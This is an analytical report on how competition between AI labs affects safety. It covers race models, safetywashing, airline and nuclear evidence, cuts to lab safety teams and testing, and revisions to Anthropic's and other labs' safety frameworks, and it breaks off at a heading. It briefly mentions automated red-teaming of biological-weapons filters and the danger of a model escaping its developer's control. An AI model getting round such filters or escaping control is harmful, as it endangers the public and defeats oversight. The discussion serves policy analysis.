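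Secrecy matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. At a risk of 12%, a nine-month delay in learning of a rival's progress would be enough to end the arrangement. Any delay leaves a race between the two firms possible, whatever the risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal progress. This would help only if the findings reached the other labs quickly.

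At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but doubted anyone could enforce it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such a pause is hard to arrange.

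Here a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes from developing the technology further, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, they don't race forever. Eventually the risk of continuing outweighs the profit from getting ahead, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. One firm can then stop, knowing that the other will see this and have no reason to go on.

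When news is delayed, stopping first becomes risky. The firm that stops falls behind, and its rival's work still endangers it until the rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, each firm's best response to a racing rival is to keep racing, and disaster is certain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, though, news has to travel extremely slowly for endless racing to sustain itself. If their unit of time is a year, a race would end in disaster after one year on average, and news would have to take more than 15 years on average to arrive. Surviving is worth so much more than racing in this example that even a small chance of the rival noticing in time justifies stopping.

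Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm fears that the other is a type that will never stop, whatever it learns. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, their formulas give the following results:

- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, both always race.
- Between about 9% and 17%, they might both stop immediately or both race forever.
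- Above about 17%, endless racing can't sustain itself, because stopping first is worth the gamble.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can discourage firms from stopping, until the news becomes fast enough. If firms plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped, and quick confirmation adds to the temptation by shortening the wait. In the example, firms that put the chance of a cooperative rival at about 8% can agree to stop together if news takes more than about two years and four months. The agreement fails at shorter delays, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is under seven months. This is a reason for caution about partial transparency, but the problem arises only when each firm is almost certain that its rival will never stop.

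Real labs can resume work after a pause, so they should lose less by stopping first than labs in this model do. They also have to trust more than one rival.

### Releasing too early, or letting a rival go first

Choi and colleagues study when firms release a product rather than how fast they do research. In their model, each of two firms can release its product now, or test it privately first and release it later if it passes. A firm that releases early keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

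Suppose two labs have similar products, with a 70% chance that both are safe and a 30% chance that neither is. If the products are safe, the market is worth $100 million in each of two periods. If they are unsafe, releasing them costs $300 million in liability, after which the labs withdraw them. Labs that release together split the market and the liability equally. Testing in the first period would reveal whether the products are safe.

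If both labs wait, each expects to earn $35 million, from a 70% chance of getting half of a safe $100 million market. If only one releases early, it expects to lose $20 million in the first period (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300). But if being first gives it 80% of the market in the second period, it expects to earn $56 million then, for a total of $36 million, which is $1 million more than it would get by waiting.

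Its rival would now expect $14 million if it waited and $25 million if it also released early. Both therefore release untested products and expect $25 million each, $10 million less than if both had waited. If being first gave no lasting advantage, a lab that released early would expect $15 million, and both would test.

Premature release is more likely when labs' technologies resemble each other. If one lab's product turns out to be safe, its rival's probably will too, so the lab can expect serious competition later and has more to gain from taking customers early. This is a realistic concern because many labs use similar methods. Choi and colleagues also find cases in which a firm would wait if its rival waited, but releases early because it fears missing out.

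Similarity can also have the opposite effect. When private tests are poor, a rival's release may be the best available test, so each firm would like the other to take the risk. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" because the firms' combined profits would be higher if both released early. But they find that when a disaster would greatly harm the public, society is usually better off if both wait. In that case, a lab that waits for a competitor to make the mistakes may be doing the right thing out of self-interest.

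The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. This assumption holds much better for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice than for a disaster nobody can undo.

### The safety that customers pay for

Customers have the strongest reason to pay for safety when they would suffer the harm themselves and can tell which product prevents it. A business will soon notice if a coding assistant has deleted its files, and it can switch to a safer one. A lab will therefore probably win customers by training its model to check before deleting anything.

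Security against theft is harder to sell because customers can't inspect a lab's computers, even though a company would suffer if someone stole the documents it had given a chatbot. The company can ask for an audit or a contract that makes the lab pay for a breach. Protection against very rare failures is even harder to sell. A hospital can discover within weeks that a model often gets drug doses wrong, but it may use the model for years without seeing a one-in-a-million error.

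Safeguards against biological weapons mostly protect people who aren't the lab's customers. The customers most likely to notice these safeguards are biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses. Customer demand may therefore push a lab to weaken them, unless customers also worry about being associated with a lab that enabled an attack.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, express the difference as a "safety tax", the extra cost of making a system safe. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

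*s* = *A* · *X*<sup>α</sup> · *p*<sup>−θ</sup>,

where *X* is the computing it spends on safety, *p* is the system's performance, and *A* measures how productive safety work is. Here α measures how quickly safety improves with computing, and θ measures how much harder a better system is to make safe. A large θ means a large safety tax. If θ is negative, improving performance makes the system safer too.

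They suggest that the tax may be small or negative where buyers reject unsafe products, as with self-driving cars. Few people would buy one that drove fast but often crashed. Even there, some precautions make the product less useful, such as the speed limit in Askell and colleagues' example.

The size of the tax, θ, also affects what happens when computing gets cheaper. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing spent on them, and a developer doubles both budgets. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%, but if θ is 1.5, they fall by 16%. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical developers compete, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is 0.5 and more likely if it is 1.5. The self-driving car example illustrates the tax but doesn't measure it for a frontier model.

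When safety and performance improve together, it is hard to decide how much credit a lab deserves. A lab may present ordinary product improvement as safety work, which critics call safetywashing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested for this problem across dozens of language models. They combined each model's results on standard ability tests into a single score, then measured how closely those scores correlated with the models' results on safety tests.

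More capable models scored better on many of the safety tests, and the relationship was close. These included TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On such a test, a lab could report better safety each year just by building more capable models. Scores on other tests had little relationship to capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse.

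When scores on a safety test correlate highly with ability, a better score is weak evidence of extra effort. The improvement can still be worthwhile, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users. A low correlation doesn't show that a test measures something important. The results also come from models that are now more than two years old, so they don't show which safety tests track ability today.

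### Airlines and nuclear plants

Other dangerous industries have longer records than AI. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether financially weaker airlines had more accidents. She compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) with its accident rate the following year, so that an accident was less likely to have caused the poor profits. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan operations, and industry-wide changes from year to year.

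An airline profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But it was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the high profits and the safe flights.

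The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the study, where one extra point of margin was associated with 2 to 3% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect for the largest ones. Accidents were too rare to show that the groups really differed, so she also examined less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. In that data, an extra point of margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but with more at large ones. Airlines reported these incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them.

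Rose suggests several possible reasons. An airline short of cash may be unable to pay for newer planes or extra training. One close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a crash, and may also care less about its long-term reputation. Regulators might watch the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less room to cut spending on safety.

Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, where he worked. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. If this is right, the most dangerous time may be when a company is close to a target and a small saving could help it get there. Rose's method wouldn't have detected this pattern.

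The evidence from nuclear power looks more favorable to markets. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that weren't, which removes trends that affected the whole industry.

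Hausman found that safety improved after nuclear reactors were sold. In an article for the London School of Economics, she adds that the sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and that workers received less radiation (Hausman, 2014). The reactors also produced much more electricity. The safety estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

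Her explanation is that a nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so every day it operates in a competitive market can be very profitable. If a safety problem shuts it down, the owner loses those profits and has to pay for repairs. A regulated utility has a weaker incentive to avoid the shutdown, because regulators set its prices to cover its costs.

The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safer conclusion is that nobody has shown that the sales harmed safety, rather than that the sales improved it.

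The two studies measured different things, which may explain why one seems to warn about commercial pressure and the other to defend it. Rose studied what happened when airlines earned less, whereas Hausman studied what happened when reactors were exposed to market prices, often while earning large operating profits. In both industries, companies may be more careful when they have good profits to lose. Hausman warns that the owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs. Rose found no sign that accidents became more common after the US deregulated airline competition in 1978, so her results aren't evidence that competition itself made flying more dangerous.

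The nuclear result also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Hausman thinks it might not hold under weaker rules, and says owners' private incentives are inadequate because their liability for a catastrophe is limited. Her data can't show directly whether a catastrophe became less likely.

An AI lab's financial reason to be careful, then, depends on what a safety failure would cost it. If a failure took a profitable model offline for a month, the lab would have the same kind of reason to prevent it as the owner of a reactor. If the model stayed on sale, the lab might lose very little. OpenAI was making large losses in late 2026, but unlike Rose's weaker airlines, it could still hope to raise money from investors to pay for safety work. Neither nuclear power nor the airline industry is a good comparison for the race between labs. A reactor owner that spent an extra month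 on maintenance, for example, didn't risk losing the whole electricity market to a rival.

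## What did labs cut or weaken as competition grew?

Since 2023, AI labs have closed safety teams, shortened tests, published safety reports late and withdrawn promises. These changes alone don't show that competition was the cause. A lab may close a team because its leaders quit, or finish testing sooner because software now does most of it.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years.

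Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him it never came close to using the promised 20%.

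The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a share of the computing OpenAI had in mid-2023, and that amount stayed the same while the company's supply grew. If the supply grew fivefold, the promised share would fall from 20% to 4% of the total. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how it would spread the computing over the four years, so a slow first year might not have broken the promise. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, which made the promise very hard to keep.

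Factors other than competition could also explain why Sutskever's team lost arguments over chips. In November 2023 he had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman returned within days. That conflict might have weakened his team's position at any company. Leike's complaint about products does point to commercial pressure, but even a lab without rivals would have wanted chips to serve ChatGPT's millions of users.

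### Teams that closed and people who left

Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, had about 30 people on its ethics and society team in 2020. It reduced the team to about seven in a reorganization in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023. According to the newsletter Platformer, a Microsoft vice president told the team after the reorganization that the pressure from top executives to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very, very high". Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said that more people across the company were working on responsible AI than before.

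Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI. The move could have weakened their work, because they answered to managers with products to release, or made it more useful by bringing them closer to the people building the models.

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for very capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, one of Askell's co-authors on the 2019 paper about competition and safety, left at the same time. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, but said he was leaving mainly because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish.

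Other people who left OpenAI were more critical. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He told Fortune in August 2024 that, by his estimate, about 30 people had once worked on the safety of such systems and about 16 remained. He described the departures as people giving up individually, not as a decision by OpenAI to cut staff.

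Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, argued that competition pushes every lab to go faster, because even if one lab wants to develop AGI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up. His argument closely matches the race models, but it is about the whole industry and includes no example of a test or project that OpenAI dropped.

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, gave a different account. When he left for Anthropic in August 2024 to work on alignment, he wrote that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment research and that a lack of support for it was not why he was leaving.

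Public statements from former employees are a skewed sample. Unhappy people have more reason to speak up, and some had joined a competitor. But some critics may have stayed quiet, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, with their vested shares at risk if they refused. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Departures also don't measure how much safety work the industry lost. Leike, like Schulman, went to Anthropic, where he continued doing alignment research.

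### Less time for testing

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had sent launch party invitations before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI launched it the day before the conference began.

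In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with eight people, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to check new models, down from months. Some had less than a week with the o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The testers blamed competitive pressure. METR had o3 for about three weeks before release and warned that its evaluation was limited.

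OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is plausible, because a lab that releases many similar models can reuse its tests, and software can try thousands of prompts overnight. But automation can't explain why a launch date fell the day before a rival's conference. OpenAI's reply also confirms that testing took less time. The evidence that testing became worse is weaker, because it comes mostly from anonymous testers and nobody has published a comparison of what the longer and shorter tests found.

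### Late and missing safety reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. Labs usually describe their tests of a particular model in a separate document called a model card or system card.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The labs themselves define what counts as "experimental" or "frontier", and people outside both companies were already using the models.

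xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It published one in August. In between, it released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and a model card followed in August.

Writing up finished tests takes little effort compared with training a model, so a long delay in publishing a report suggests either that the tests weren't finished or that publishing them was a low priority. Competition could explain either one, because quick releases leave less time and a lab may not want rivals to see its results. A late report doesn't mean that a lab skipped its tests, however, and xAI's case is also hard to call a cut because the company was only two years old and had no earlier practice of publishing such reports.

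### What labs disclose about safety spending

The best recent figure on resources comes from Anthropic, where safety work used about 6% of research and development computing in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12%.

If that week in July was typical and all computing cost the same, safety work would have used about $580 million of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That would be about 5% of the company's spending on research and customers combined, which happens to match the share Gan assumed in his model.

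In one week of 2026, Anthropic used 6% of its research computing for safety work in general, much less than the 20% OpenAI once promised for long-term alignment alone. But the percentages are of different totals, and Anthropic's 6% may be far more computing than 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023. Data from a single week also can't show whether Anthropic's share is rising or falling.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects the numbers it reports to shift if labs coordinate to slow down, which suggests that its current choices depend partly on what its rivals are doing. The remark covers all of its measurements, including how much research AI leads, so it isn't a direct admission that safety would get more computing without rivals.

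Anthropic says it published the figures to narrow the gap between what labs know and what the public knows (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But labs still don't routinely publish how many people work on safety, how much they spend on it or how long they test each model. Epoch AI, a research group, divides the spending of three AI companies into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. It also can't separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Without several years of safety figures, nobody outside the labs can tell whether safety's share has fallen.

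### Anthropic's promise to pause

Promises are easier to track, because labs publish them and the old versions remain available. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Both are researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but they were giving their own views.

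The original RSP consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic needed stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't prepare them in time, it would pause. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But the promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic widened the exception in the second version, in October 2024. Anthropic could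 then lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic changed several other rules before 2026. In October 2024 it raised the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also admitted that, under the first version of its policy, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy updates page that these lapses posed minimal risk and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The reason for the longer interval is reasonable, because rushed tests may find less even when they are run more often.

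A change in May 2025 looks more suspicious. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had required protection against theft by insiders, except the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. That may be true, but changing a requirement just before it takes effect makes it hard to tell whether the lab would have met the old one.

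### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. The table compares the main rules.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training and release | Promise to delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Protection against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | At least ASL-3, whatever rivals do |
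| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No special rule |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | Public goals, which aren't binding |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't cross the entry-level researcher threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one year.

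Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Ability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. A slower laboratory study took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had also acted slowly. One company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the best-equipped states was "currently not possible".

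The most important reason was competition. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet, but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

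The other reasons alone wouldn't have been enough for Anthropic to change its policy. A lab without rivals could wait, as the old policy required, when a test was inconclusive or a security standard was impossible to meet. Anthropic became unwilling to wait because other labs would continue developing their models.

In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and to reporting whether it meets them. Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report on its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both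 approve the report.

Anthropic must have outside experts review a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the new AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. METR reviewed part of the first report even though none of Anthropic's models required it at the time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public. METR saw some of that evidence and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

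Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then became more positive. They worry most that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have caused a scandal, whereas a Risk Report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway will attract less attention. They also fear that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

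Supporters of Anthropic's new policy prefer it to a promise to pause, which they had always doubted the company would keep. The old policy's exception for careless rivals gave Anthropic a way out. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in use.

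This defense is convincing about honesty but less convincing about how much Anthropic had to give up. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing very capable models. Neither would have forced it to stop while its rivals went on. Williams and Freund add that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because the company let the old promise seem more binding than it was.

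### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, sets out how the company will respond to competitors. The strictest parts apply to "highly capable" models, those above the AI research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
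- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will at least match their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless competitor. Close races are the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic's first promise resembles the leader's behavior in that model, because it requires caution only while the company has a lead. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment.

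There is a good argument for conditional promises. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a lab may slow down only if it expects its rivals to. A lab that promises to be careful if its rivals are careful gives them a reason to slow down, whereas a promise to pause even if rivals don't may not be believable. But rivals have to be able to see whether the conditions hold. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information about other labs to tell and will have to use its judgment.

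### The policy since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside checks. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review and reject a proposed reviewer. In July, Anthropic also agreed to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report. But it narrowed access to the complete version, which it had promised to share with all staff who have regular clearance. It now guarantees only that at least 200 employees will have access, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

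Anthropic rewrote the AI research threshold twice. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and if that progress is probably due to AI doing the research and is likely to accelerate further. In July it clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI tools are only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. A critic could reasonably suspect Anthropic of moving the limit as its models approached it.

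Later events make this suspicion less convincing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. A company trying to avoid its own limit could have waited for firmer evidence.

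This fits Williams and Freund's point about incentives, since a lab will admit more when the admission triggers weaker requirements. Under the old policy, a much lower level of ability would have required Anthropic to make a case that the risks were acceptable. The new policy mainly requires Anthropic to continue its security, monitoring and testing projects and report on them, unless one of the promises about competitors applies.

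Some of those projects are ahead of schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a goal set for January 2027. The goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. That goal was demanding and measurable. An earlier goal, to launch ambitious security research, was easier to meet because Anthropic only had to start the research.

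On November 30, Anthropic said it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So the company has held back even though it dropped its promise to do so. But a voluntary pause is easier to end than one a policy requires, and this one doesn't cover training. Version 3.4 of the company's policy was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

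### Similar clauses at other labs

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that applies if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

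These conditions are stricter than a headline might suggest, but they don't stop standards from falling. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. A third lab with the same rule could then cite the rival and do the same. Each could argue that its own change added little to the danger, yet the least careful lab would have lowered the standard for all of them. Outsiders would at least find out, because the rule requires labs to announce any change.

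Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. The company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it might not adopt them itself unless other organizations adopted similar ones. This gives DeepMind more room to forgo safeguards than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, since that clause applies only after a rival has released something and only under a list of conditions.

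Meta took a less direct approach in the framework it published the same month, asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. On a natural reading, Meta's model would no longer do so once a competitor had released one that gives the same help, so the competitor's release would make it easier for Meta to release its own. This was Meta's first framework of the kind, so it didn't weaken an earlier one.

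Such comparisons make sense only where a second model adds little to the danger. If anyone can already download a dangerous model, for example, strict limits on an equally capable one prevent less harm. But a second model that escapes its developer's control could cause a new disaster no matter how many others exist. The AI Safety Index, which grades labs, has also found that labs weakened their pledges.

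### Which changes can we trace to competition?

| Change | Cause | Reason for this judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Competition, named by the lab | It argued that less careful labs would set the pace |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind make safeguards depend on others | Competition, named by the labs | Their frameworks refer directly to other developers |
| One-week test of GPT-4o | Competition, inferred | The launch came a day before Google's conference |
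| Shorter tests of o3 | Competition, inferred | Testers blamed competition, but OpenAI credited automation |
| Superalignment team doesn't get its computing | Competition, inferred | Products needed the same chips, but the team's leader had also fallen out with Altman |
| Microsoft closes its ethics team | Competition, inferred | An executive described pressure for speed |
| Late reports from Google and xAI | Competition, inferred | Both were releasing models quickly, but neither blamed a rival |
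| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Competition, weakly inferred | The change came eight days before a launch |
| OpenAI closes its AGI Readiness team | Better explanation | Its leader left to work independently |
| Anthropic tests less often | Better explanation | Rushed tests had been of lower quality |

Every case in which a lab cited competition concerns a written promise. A lab has to give a reason when it changes a public policy but can move chips from one team to another without telling anyone, so these cases don't show that competition affects promises more than resources.

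A lab's own explanation may also be self-serving, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting it wanted the revenue. Anthropic's explanation is more credible because it matches what the company's leader says about the industry in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", but he also thinks a careful lab can counteract it with a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. The RSP is the best example for his view, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. Competition therefore seems to have helped spread these promises at first and later helped weaken them.

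## Can a lab's legal structure protect safety from investors?

Anthropic's directors could drop the company's promise to pause because they control its safety policy. At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can replace them if they put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have legal structures that limit this power, and investors have given them many billions of dollars anyway.

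### How owners put pressure on a lab

Investors have influence over a lab mainly because it will need more of their money. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its November 2026 listing and a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, well over what it raised plus the cash it already had. Customers or investors will have to cover the difference, so the company has to care what investors would think of a long delay.

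Labs also pay their staff partly in shares. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, and that each of its seven founders has more than $20 billion. If a two-month delay cut the share price by 5%, the employees' shares would lose $11.6 billion in value. The founders have promised 80% of their shares to charity, but each would still keep shares worth over $4 billion.

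A fall in the share price affects staff and means the company must give up more shares for every dollar it raises next, though it doesn't take any cash from the company. Expectations of growth make a fall more likely. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's 45% revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 "not good growth".

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. Anthropic's directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

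The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so a board that discusses a risky model and then releases it on time has probably balanced them, just as a board that delays the release has.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. They normally need to own 2% of the company, but if it is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. Two percent of Anthropic would cost more than $20 billion, so its listing has made a lawsuit possible for many more people. Someone whose hospital lost its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack might have other legal claims, but couldn't sue over this duty without enough shares.

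A shareholder who sued over a director's decision would probably lose. Courts accept the decision if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it. Owning shares in the company doesn't count as a conflict by itself. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit only every two years, and Delaware doesn't require an outside audit.

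The duty is more useful as a defense. If Anthropic delays a model and a shareholder sues over the lost profit, the directors can reply that the law required them to consider the public too. The duty therefore protects directors who want to be careful, but does little to influence the others. A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI did so after about a year, according to lecture slides by Gadinis (2026).

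### Who controls Anthropic

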